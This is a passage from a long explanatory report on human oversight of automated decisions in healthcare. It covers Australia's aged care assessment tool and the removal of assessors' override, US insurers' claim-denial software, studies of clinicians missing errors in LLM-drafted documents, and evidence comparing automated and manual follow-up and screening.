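From November 2025, people lodged 989 requests for review of the tool's decisions, according to Liao, compared with 170 in the whole of the 2024–25 financial year under the old system. If the count of 989 runs to early June 2026, as it appears to, that is about 140 requests a month instead of 14. By early June, the department had finalised 606 of them:

| Outcome | Requests | Share of those finalised |
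|---|---|---|
| Affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not accounted for | 65 | 11% |

Critics and defenders of the tool could use the number 132 to produce very different figures, neither of which is an error rate. Dividing it by the 224 cases in which the department affirmed or changed the decision gives 59 percent, which a critic could report as how often the tool was wrong. A defender could instead divide it by everyone assessed since November and get a small fraction of one percent, or close to it.

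The 59 percent comes from people who knew they could object, believed they had a case and objected in writing within 28 days. They are probably more likely than other applicants to have had a wrong result. The defender's figure counts everyone who did not object as having had a correct result. But the widow may not realise that her funding is low, and an applicant with no family nearby may decide that some help now is better than an argument. Reviewing only the alerts from an alert system has the same problem, because nobody follows up the patients it did not flag.

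The outcomes are also hard to interpret. A decision may change because the original answers were wrong or because the applicant's health has worsened. If reviewers must apply the same fixed rules as delegates, they will affirm a result that follows the rules even if it leaves the person without enough help. The 215 withdrawals could include people who obtained a new assessment, people who gave up and people who died. The total does show that far more people are contesting decisions, though publicity about the tool may account for some of the rise.

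The industry's evidence has similar limits. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has collected more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers earn more when their clients receive more funding, and the examples don't show how often the tool is wrong. They could still show which kinds of applicant the rules handle badly, as cases of motor neurone disease already have.

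### The Ombudsman and Parliament

In April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an investigation into the tool. In *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the Australian Human Rights Commission called human oversight, transparency and review essential to protecting older people.

The Ombudsman's report, published on 26 October, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that assessors had no legal authority to replace a result they judged clinically inappropriate, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). It also found that public information did not adequately explain how answers became results, and called the tool a "technological black box" unless the department disclosed more. A year earlier, an official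 had written in an internal email that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Both descriptions can be true, because outsiders cannot check even a simple formula they do not have. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman could not yet say whether experts could reproduce the algorithm's results.

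The report assessed the department against the findings of another royal commission, which examined Robodebt, a scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients. The department had not complied with two of that commission's recommendations. One called for plain-language explanations, a way to seek review and public access to the rules. The other called for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Liao reports that Peter Willcocks, who sits on a panel that advises the government on aged care, has likened the tool to Robodebt. Healthed considers the comparison inexact because Robodebt issued notices without human involvement in individual cases, whereas an assessor still interviews each aged care applicant. However, the assessor can protect the applicant only if the rules allow the assessor's observations to affect the result.

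The Ombudsman's findings concern legal authority, explanation and oversight. The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. The department defended the tool by citing the 2023 pilot and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that these trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

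Parliament had already tried to restore the override. Butler announced a three-month review of the tool in June, but the department's terms left out human oversight (Egan, 2026, *Human oversight not part of IAT review*). On 2 July the Senate passed a bill sponsored by the Coalition, the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock (The Greens, 2026, *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*). The bill would let qualified assessors change a result when they believe the tool has underrated someone's needs or priority. Decision notices would have to explain how the tool was used, and anyone assessed since November 2025 who thought their result was wrong could ask for a new assessment.

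If assessors used the override only to raise funding, costs would rise, and some of the differences that Butler described might return. Requiring assessors to record their reasons would at least let the department see who used the override most, and for whom. The governing Labor Party opposed the bill and later moved to shut down debate on it. Aged Care Insite describes the bill as stalled.

*Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that Rae promised a government alternative on the day of the Senate vote. Under it, assessment organisations could refer a case to the head of the department when the tool had not captured a person's needs. The Inspector-General thought this fell well short of an override at the point of assessment. In October the Ombudsman recommended that delegates themselves have the power to replace a decision that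 is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to its own narrower route.

The government expects that route to open in January 2027, for exceptional circumstances. An independent review of the funding and priority rules is due to report in the first half of the year. A referral route could correct serious errors quickly if the department staffs it well. But an assessor must first decide that a case is exceptional, and a system that underrates dementia would produce many ordinary errors that may not qualify.

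### American reviewers who can say no

In American health insurance, a doctor can usually overrule the software, and the dispute is about how often doctors do so.

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a system at the insurer Cigna called PxDx. It compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna covers for that diagnosis. When the two do not match, the claim goes to a company doctor, who can reject claims in batches. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the system speeds up payment for routine tests and that no one is denied care, since the review takes place after treatment.

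In its reply, Cigna says its system does not refuse treatment in advance, but a patient left with the bill may avoid the next test. The reply does not explain what a doctor could check in 1.2 seconds. Patients sued the company in California in 2023, alleging that the practice is unlawful.

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used software called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient would need to stay in a nursing or rehabilitation facility after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued in Minnesota, alleging that the company used these estimates to stop paying for care the patients still needed, overriding their doctors. UnitedHealth says that the tool only helps to plan care, and that its medical directors make coverage decisions using Medicare's criteria. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but let those for breach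 of contract and of the duty of good faith proceed. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

The complaint also alleges that more than 90 percent of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. Many accounts report this as a 90 percent error rate, but it covers only appealed denials, and according to the complaint, about 0.2 percent of patients appeal.

Appeals reveal little about how many denials are wrong, because most denials are never appealed. KFF, a health policy research group, found that Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the government's own Medicare insurance, denied about 3.2 million requests for advance approval nationwide in 2023. Patients or doctors appealed 11.7 percent of the denials, and the plans wholly or partly reversed 81.7 percent of those. The plans therefore reversed just under 10 percent of all denials and upheld about 2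 percent on appeal. The other 88 percent were never appealed, so even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere between 10 and 98 percent.

Traditional Medicare has seldom required advance approval, but a pilot called WISeR began to change that in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI and other software to review requests for selected treatments, such as skin substitutes and nerve stimulators. Medicare requires a licensed clinician to make any decision to refuse payment. It also pays the companies a share of the money their refusals save, which gives them a reason to prefer clinicians who seldom disagree with the software. To judge whether the clinicians' review is real, an outsider would need to know how long they spend on each case and how often they reject the software's advice.

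### Who has to act

Whether staff can override the algorithm determines who has to correct an error. An assessor with an override could raise the Melbourne widow's funding level that afternoon. Without one, she or a relative must recognise the error and write to the department, and she receives the lower level of help while she waits. At the start of June, 383 of the 989 requests for review were still open. A right of appeal helps less when someone's health is failing, because a correct decision may arrive after she has fallen or moved into a nursing home.

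An override that no one uses may be the hardest of these problems to detect. Australian assessors complained publicly within weeks because the rules stopped them from acting. A reviewer who signs off a batch of denials in a few seconds has no such reason to complain, and the records show that a doctor approved each one. A low rate of disagreement could mean that the software is accurate or that the doctor isn't reading the cases.

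Australia could learn more about its tool before settling who decides. Assessors already speak to everyone who applies. If the software let them record that a result looked wrong, even when they could not change it, the department would have evidence about all applicants instead of only those who managed to object. An assessor's disagreement would not prove an error, so a second clinician could examine samples of both the disputed and undisputed results.

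## Do clinicians catch the errors when they review automated output?

A clinician's power to overrule software helps a patient only if the clinician notices that the software is wrong. Hospitals that use LLMs to draft notes, letters and replies to patients rely on clinicians to catch errors, since they are supposed to read and approve each draft. Researchers have tested this safeguard by planting errors in automated output, or by tracing the software's own errors, and counting how many the clinicians corrected. The results depend heavily on the kind of error.

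### Twenty doctors and four flawed replies

Many American patients message their doctors through an online portal, and by 2025 more than 100 health systems were using AI to help clinicians with these messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. In a study published that year in npj Digital Medicine, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the physician could edit before "sending" it.

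Four of the replies were flawed. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency whose urgency ChatGPT Health also sometimes underestimated.

The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed, on average, two-thirds of the four flawed AI-drafted replies. At least 13 missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between 35 and 45 percent sent the flawed replies unchanged. Only five noticed a child's ketoacidosis. Afterwards, 90 percent said they trusted the drafts, and 75 percent thought them safe to use.

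Twenty people and four errors are too few for a precise rate, and the physicians knew that no real patient was waiting. The study also had no comparison group writing replies without AI, so we don't know how many physicians would have missed the blood clot anyway. But these physicians started with a diagnosis for the child on the screen, which they would otherwise have had to think of themselves.

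### What slipped through in an emergency department

A trial posted in October 2026 followed errors that the software made on its own, in documents for real patients. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, describes how researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to one of two groups. One group got standard documents assembled from templates, and the other got documents that an LLM had drafted and a doctor had reviewed. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with LLM drafts. Doctors edited 48 of those 58 drafts, with very uneven results:

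| Type of error | In the drafts | Corrected | Left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported additions | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Abbreviations expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 | 16 |

An unsupported addition is a statement with no basis in the child's record, such as a test that nobody did. The doctor has usually just seen the child, so the statement contradicts what they remember. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to spot. For example, "BS normal" may refer to bowel sounds or breath sounds, and either is plausible in a discharge summary.

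The researchers rated no discrepancy in the 117 final records as seriously consequential, and families in the two groups understood their instructions about equally well. However, only 58 of the records were LLM-assisted. Even if 5 percent of such records contained a serious discrepancy, a sample of 58 would have about a one-in-twenty chance of containing none. The trial also took place at a single hospital, left nearly a quarter of the randomised children out of the analysis, and did not follow the children's health after they went home.

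### Why counting edits does not measure safety

Hospitals and researchers often judge review by how much clinicians change the draft. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, common measures for AI-drafted replies include message length and edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the draft into the final version. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* counted 556 insertions, 393 deletions and 855 replacements in 200 notes by 73 clinicians. Such counts can help developers improve the drafts, but they don't show which errors clinicians left uncorrected.

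In the emergency department, doctors edited 83 percent of the drafts, yet 20 of the 44 errors in the table remained. Similarly, in Biro's study, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and at most nine sent any given flawed reply unedited, so at least four physicians edited each flawed reply and still left the error in.

The size of an edit also doesn't show how important it is. Correcting the name of a medicine may take one letter, while making a reply sound friendlier may take thirty words. A fall in the number of edits over a year may mean that the model has improved or that clinicians have stopped reading carefully.

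To measure safety, someone has to compare each unedited draft with the patient's record, list the errors, and check which remain in the signed version. Yesil recommends comparing drafts with final records, but that comparison alone would only count edits.

Asking reviewers to report errors has the same weakness, because they can't report the errors they miss. A hospital pilot described in epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) covered 384 discharges, and physicians used text from the AI's draft in 57 percent of them. They also gave detailed feedback on 100 summaries. TechTarget reports that they flagged omissions in 25 percent of summaries, inaccuracies in 20 percent and hallucinations (invented content) in 2 percent, and rated 88 percent as having no potential for harm. The researchers were reassured that physicians could identify the omissions during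 review. But the study counted only the omissions that physicians identified, so it can't show how many others there were.

A separate audit can find more errors. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) examined GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits and found that 47 percent omitted relevant information and 42 percent contained hallucinations. Most of the errors were minor, and only three were rated as capable of causing permanent harm or worse. GPT-4 is an old model, so its error rates don't apply to current software.

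### Review still removes errors

An approval step that misses some errors can be much better than no approval step. Human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent, according to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare. Reviewers may do better with these notes because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, and a doctor may remember what they dictated.

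Invented events are also fairly easy to catch. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* includes an audit of 50 drafts, one of which described a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the claim, and the least experienced one left it in.

Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, compared edited drafts with the alternatives. Eye doctors at Kyoto University Hospital wrote discharge summaries and referral letters for six simulated patients, either from scratch or by editing an LLM's draft. Specialists then scored the documents out of 10 without knowing who or what had written them:

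| | Discharge summary | Referral letter |
|---|---|---|
| LLM draft, edited by a doctor | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Doctor alone | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| LLM draft, unedited | 6.0 | 5.3 |

Only 17 doctors completed the study, and a single specialist scored each case. Edited drafts scored higher than doctors' own writing for both kinds of document, which is a fair reason for a hospital to want them, but in the main analysis the difference was statistically significant only for referral letters. Editing did not save a significant amount of time. The scores measure overall quality, so a document could score 8 and still contain a dangerous error.

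### Experiments with wrong advice

Clinicians also review diagnoses and recommendations, and here researchers have planted errors on purpose. In a study published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The product did not exist. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

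| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps exaggerate the harm from wrong advice, because the middle column shows how radiologists did when they were given the right answer, not how they would have done alone. Clinics would also probably soon stop using a product that was wrong for 30 percent of images. But wrong advice can make clinicians perform worse than they would with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered diagnostic accuracy well below its starting level.

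Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour AI course, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

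Both scores are averages over all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered the physicians' scores on those cases by about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but the physicians still showed substantial automation bias after it.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, using a system the researchers built to search dermatology guidelines and textbooks, answer questions and cite the passages it used. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries first answered each of 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the system's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and could change their own answer.

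Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, so the system helped far more often than it hurt. When the physician and the system had disagreed, the outcome depended on the citations:

| | A citation seemed to support the system | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| System right, physician wrong at first: physician adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
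| System wrong, physician right at first: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a citation looked convincing, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The cited passage was often about the right disease or drug but did not establish the answer. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which citations looked convincing. Physicians who already doubted their own answer may have judged the citations more generously, so the citations may not have caused all of the difference.

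Clinicians also sometimes fail to follow good automated advice. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics. An LLM checked the notes of clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, and showed a red alert when it detected a critical concern. A panel of family doctors reviewed 1,000 red-alert outputs and rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of their decisions unjustified.

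Frequent disagreement with the software therefore does not prove careful review any more than frequent agreement does. A hospital has to know in which cases clinicians were right to disagree.

### How an error gets past a reviewer

The child with ketoacidosis illustrates several causes of missed errors. One is that most drafts are fine, so a doctor who has approved dozens without a problem expects the next one to be fine too. Biro and colleagues suggest that this "may have resulted in vigilance decrement", a loss of alertness over time, even though 4 of their 18 drafts were flawed. In a clinic where 1 draft in 100 is flawed, a doctor who answers 20 messages a day would see about one flawed draft a week. Doctors may be less alert there than in an experiment, although they may also take more care with patients they know.

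Better software can make reviewers less attentive and still be safer overall. Suppose software makes 10 errors per 100 drafts and reviewers catch 70 percent, so three get through. If an improved version makes one error per 100 drafts and reviewers catch 30 percent, fewer than one gets through on average. But the remaining errors are harder to find, and reviewers can't be relied on to catch them.

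Time also limits review, because a careful check can use up the time the hospital hoped to save. In one study of 10,679 replies to patients, access to AI drafts increased the time physicians spent reading and did not change the time they spent replying, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*. In simulations covered by *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. Researchers at Dartmouth led an analysis of more than 146,000 portal conversations and concluded that the drafts can add editing work, according to C4TBH's *AI drafts for patient portal replies*. A doctor who doesn't have time to check carefully will skim, as Cigna's doctors presumably did when they rejected claims in batches.

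Readers who skim rely on how the text sounds. Doctors have long treated clumsy writing as a warning sign, but LLMs write errors as smoothly as correct statements. Yesil's *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (2026) describes a trial in which acute-care doctors trusted fabricated research summaries because the prose was polished. It's less clear whether LLMs produce more automation bias than older software did. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern, but none of the studies it identified had tested it directly.

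Even slow reading may not reveal an omission. The draft about the child gave general advice on stomach viruses, and a doctor could have checked every sentence without finding anything false. To see the problem, the doctor had to work out what a good reply to this parent would contain without relying on the draft. The physicians in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* also missed most omissions.

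Many omissions don't matter, though. The audit of 50 emergency department drafts found six omissions. Of the 36 notes that physicians had written by hand for the same cases, 21 left out the same item, so it was probably not very important.

Finally, the reviewer needs to check the draft against its source. Someone who sees only a discharge summary can tell whether it is coherent but not whether it is true. The source may be a week of notes, results and medication charts, and few doctors will reread all of it to approve one page. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify.

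Access to the source is not enough for clinicians to catch errors either. The physicians in Biro's study had the patient's message in front of them. Those in Chanda's study had the cited passages on screen, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and still accepted wrong answers when the topic matched.

### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer also has to know the work well enough to recognise a mistake. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) discusses pathologists who diagnose blood cancer by identifying cells under a microscope. Gitau argues that if software takes over the routine slides, pathologists will see fewer cells of every kind and may gradually lose the skill they need to notice when the software is wrong. Bainbridge made the same point about plant operators in 1983. The prediction is reasonable, but Gitau's essay offers no data on it.

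The best-known data come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, sometimes helped by software that marks possible polyps on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. They compared examinations that doctors performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after it.

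The researchers think doctors who are used to the marks search less carefully when there are none. If that is right, less careful searching meant that 60 fewer patients in every 1,000 had an adenoma found. The doctors were experienced, and three months is a short time to lose a skill, so some may have been paying less attention rather than forgetting how to look.

But the study compared different patients in two periods, and other things changed between those periods. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but that adjustment does not account for other differences in patients' health or in why they were examined. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have missed adenomas because they were busier.

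One figure supports that objection. In the second period, examinations with the software found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, also below the 28.4 percent that doctors had achieved earlier without it. Since the software normally raises detection, either the doctors' skill had fallen so far that the software couldn't make up for it, or the patients and the workload had changed. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a trial could, by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without the software for several months and then testing both groups without it.

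Doctors in training may never learn the skill at all. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* reports that warnings about this come mainly from opinion pieces and surveys. Dratsch's results support taking them seriously, because the very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as their juniors did. Hospitals that rely on senior staff to catch the software's errors will eventually need replacements who learned to read mammograms without deferring to it.

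### What has helped reviewers catch more

The evidence suggests that showing reviewers the software's reasons does not reliably help them catch its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Chanda's citations exposed some errors and disguised others.

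A warning attached to the particular case has worked better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate and clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a green, yellow or red rating of each recommendation. To produce the ratings, the researchers averaged the judgements of three other LLMs. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

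This is the most direct evidence that changing the display can reduce the damage from wrong advice, but the interval includes a very small benefit, and the trial can't show which cue worked. The researchers had also planted the errors in ChatGPT's recommendations, so three other models had a good chance of disagreeing with them. When a model makes a mistake on its own, perhaps because the case is unusual, the others may make the same mistake and turn the light green. The Kenyan software used the same three colours in real clinics, and clinicians did not fully follow the advice after most red alerts.

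Clinicians can also record their own judgement before they see the software's. They then form their first impression independently and have something to compare the output with. Chanda's physicians all worked this way, and when they were right and the system was wrong, they kept their answer 65 percent of the time. Dratsch's radiologists, who saw the suggestion with the image, mostly followed it. These results don't show that the order caused the difference, because the two studies used different doctors, tasks and software, and neither compared the two orders.

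*AI Consilium*, a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, reports that diagnosis improved over conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. That result describes overall performance, and a doctor who benefits from the AI's good advice may still accept its bad advice. The case for doctors making their own judgment before seeing the AI's therefore rests more on good sense than on trials. Doing so also takes time, since a doctor who writes a full reply before opening the AI's draft no longer needs it.

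A shorter version may be practical for messages about symptoms. Before seeing the draft, the doctor could record only how urgently the patient needs care, and the software could hold back any reply that did not match that rating. A doctor who had marked the child as an emergency would have to resolve the conflict before sending advice about a stomach bug. None of these trials tested this step, and it would not help if the doctor and the software both misread the symptoms.

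Software may be able to prevent wrongly expanded abbreviations without extra vigilance from reviewers. It could leave the doctor's shorthand as written, or prompt the doctor for the meaning before expanding it. Either change would have kept the 22 wrong expansions in the emergency department from reaching the reviewer, who caught only six of them.

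## When does automation lose fewer patients than human work does?

Software may lose fewer patients than the arrangement it replaced, even if it misses some and its reviewer catches only some of the errors. People who want more automation in healthcare argue that its critics compare software with an attentive clerk or an unhurried doctor, when the real alternative is often a tray of paper notes, a long wait for a specialist, or nobody. They see too little automation as the larger danger. Hospitals, they say, lose patients every week because staff forget things, and no scandal follows because no single fault connects the cases.

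### Two appointments that nobody booked

HSIB's *Outpatient appointments intended but not booked after inpatient stays* supports much of this argument. It concerns Pauline, a 54-year-old woman who had two hospital stays in the summer of 2018. Both times, the hospital sent her home with a plan to see a particular consultant as an outpatient, but nobody booked the appointment. She went back into hospital in December and died there in February 2019.

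HSIB did not examine Pauline's clinical care, so nothing shows that the missing appointments contributed to her death. She had also missed or cancelled several other appointments, and the hospital argued that it was already following her up through those. The investigators replied that her appointments between August and September were with nurses preparing her for a procedure, not with a consultant who could discuss what to do next.

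Hospital staff had to transfer follow-up plans between computer systems by hand. A doctor typed the plan into a four-page electronic discharge notice. A ward clerk then read the notice, the medical notes and a ward book, worked out which clinic the doctor meant, and booked it in a separate system. Pauline's June notice gave follow-up instructions under four headings on three pages. If the clinic was full, the clerk could ask a manager for advice, but nobody tracked whether the manager answered. Some wards had no clerk. HSIB cites an audit at an English trust where one unit had no clerk for about six weeks, and nobody booked a follow-up for any patient it discharged during that time.

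One clerk kept a private notebook of appointments to make and ticked them off. Another told the investigators that she would learn of a missing appointment only if the patient rang: "So the 'safety net' is the patient." When a patient did ring, staff booked the appointment without reporting an incident, which helps explain why there is no national figure for how often appointments go unbooked.

English hospitals had dedicated teams checking the progress of patients with suspected cancer and those waiting for a first specialist appointment, but had no equivalent for people leaving a ward. The safety investigator HSIB found one trust whose software tracked every outpatient automatically, and recommended national standards that would ideally use automation so that less depended on staff vigilance. HSIB was therefore asking for more automation of the same task that software at VA and Dartford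 got wrong.

### How much manual systems lose

Darent Valley Hospital, where Dartford's software wrongly discharged patients after six months, has also lost patients because there was no proper list. Medway NHS Foundation Trust runs the ear, nose and throat clinics there and at its own hospital. In July 2025 it announced that it had mismanaged the referrals of 8,849 patients, of whom 4,279 were waiting for a first appointment and 4,570 for a follow-up, test or procedure. Clinicians had rated the referrals as routine when they arrived, but a routine problem can become urgent over a long wait.

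A later check of the records found that 5,979 of the patients needed appointments, and Medway NHS Foundation Trust says it had seen them all by the end of May 2026. Reviewers commissioned by NHS England concluded that the long waits went unnoticed for many years mainly because the service had no single, reliable waiting list. They also criticised its data systems, its governance and the missed chances to raise the alarm earlier. The trust's summary of the review includes no finding on whether anyone was harmed.

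In 2009, Casalino and colleagues reviewed the records of more than 5,000 patients at 23 American primary care practices. In 7.1 percent of cases with a significant abnormal test result, the practice had either not told the patient or not recorded doing so. The rate ranged from zero to 26 percent across practices. Practices that kept records partly on paper and partly on computer did worse than those that used only one or the other, so a partial move to software may be more dangerous than staying on paper or completing the move.

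Referrals are lost more often. Patel and colleagues (2018) examined 103,737 attempts to schedule specialist referrals in a large American health system and found that only 34.8 percent led to a documented, completed appointment. Some patients in the other 65 percent will have recovered, gone elsewhere or attended a visit that nobody recorded, but the health system could not tell them from the ones who still needed care.

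At the eye clinics in a 2017 review that HSIB cites, administrative processes accounted for 54.8 percent of 145,234 episodes of patients lost to follow-up. Of the patients who were seriously harmed, 75 percent had no appointment booked even though a clinician had clearly planned one.

### Taking away the second reader

These figures show that human work loses many patients, but not that software would lose fewer. The best evidence comparing the two comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard method or AI-supported screening. According to Lund University, the software marked any suspicious areas on each mammogram and gave it a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

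The software therefore replaced the second reader for most women. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, and radiologists still decided whom to call back. According to the trial's earlier results, the number of readings fell by 44 percent.

A screening programme's lost patients are the women it reassures whose cancer then appears before their next screening. Doctors call these interval cancers. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted them over two years. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Combined with the trial's earlier count of cancers found at screening, they work out as follows:

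| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

ecancer reports that AI-supported screening reduces later diagnoses by 12 percent. The trial does not establish that. It had a non-inferiority design, which means that the researchers set out to show that the new method was not worse by more than a fixed margin, and they succeeded. A difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance, and the data are compatible with anything from about a third fewer interval cancers to nearly a fifth more.

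The statistical evidence for the rise in sensitivity is stronger, but the rise is harder to interpret. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, yet only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Many of the extra cancers might have surfaced at the next screening or later, in which case finding them early could be a gain. Others might never have caused symptoms. In both groups, 98.5 percent of healthy women were correctly given the all-clear, according to epocrates, so the software did not raise the rate of false alarms.

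AJMC quotes Gommers as saying that easing radiologists' workload might let them do other clinical tasks and shorten waiting times. This is the most persuasive argument for automation, because a hospital short of radiologists also loses patients who are waiting for a biopsy. The MASAI trial did not measure those waits. It also did not test software working alone, so a hospital could not cite it to justify removing the remaining radiologist.

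### Screening with no specialist in the room

Diabetes can damage the retina long before a person notices any loss of sight, so patients need regular screening. In the United States this usually means a separate visit to an eye specialist. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that analyses photographs of the retina and gives a result without a clinician interpreting them. Abràmoff and colleagues had tested it on 900 people in primary care clinics, where it detected 87 percent of those with more than mild diabetic eye disease and correctly cleared 91 percent of the others.

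On those figures the software misses about one affected patient in eight, and a good specialist might do better, but only for patients who make the visit. Wolf and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in 164 people with diabetes, aged 8 to 21. Half had the automated check at their diabetes clinic, and the researchers referred the other half to an eye specialist in the usual way. Within six months, everyone in the first group had completed an eye examination, compared with 22 percent of the second.

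Some of that gain came from sparing patients a trip, which a clinic could also do by taking the photograph at the same visit and sending it to a human reader. The software added an answer before the patient went home. It replaced the specialist who interprets the image, but clinic staff still took the photographs and a specialist still had to examine anyone with an abnormal result. Of the 25 young people with an abnormal result, 16 (64 percent) went on to see a specialist. That is far better than 22 percent, but the other nine had no recorded visit.

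The NHS has begun to let software rule out skin cancer. A staff member photographs a suspicious mole through a magnifying lens, and a system called DERM classifies it. When the software works autonomously, a patient whose mole it rates as harmless can leave the urgent cancer pathway without a dermatologist looking at the images. Dermatologists still assess the moles it rates as suspicious, and a person still chooses which moles to photograph.

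In 2025 NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, recommended using DERM for three years while hospitals gather more evidence, including on how well it works on black and brown skin. The argument for using it is that there are too few dermatologists, and many urgent referrals turn out to be harmless but take up appointments, which delays care for people who do have melanoma.

A melanoma that DERM rates as harmless is harder to discover than a missed breast cancer in Sweden, because the patient goes home reassured and may not return until the mole has changed. To find these melanomas, a hospital has to check its discharged patients' cancer records months or years later.

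### Checking the clinician's work

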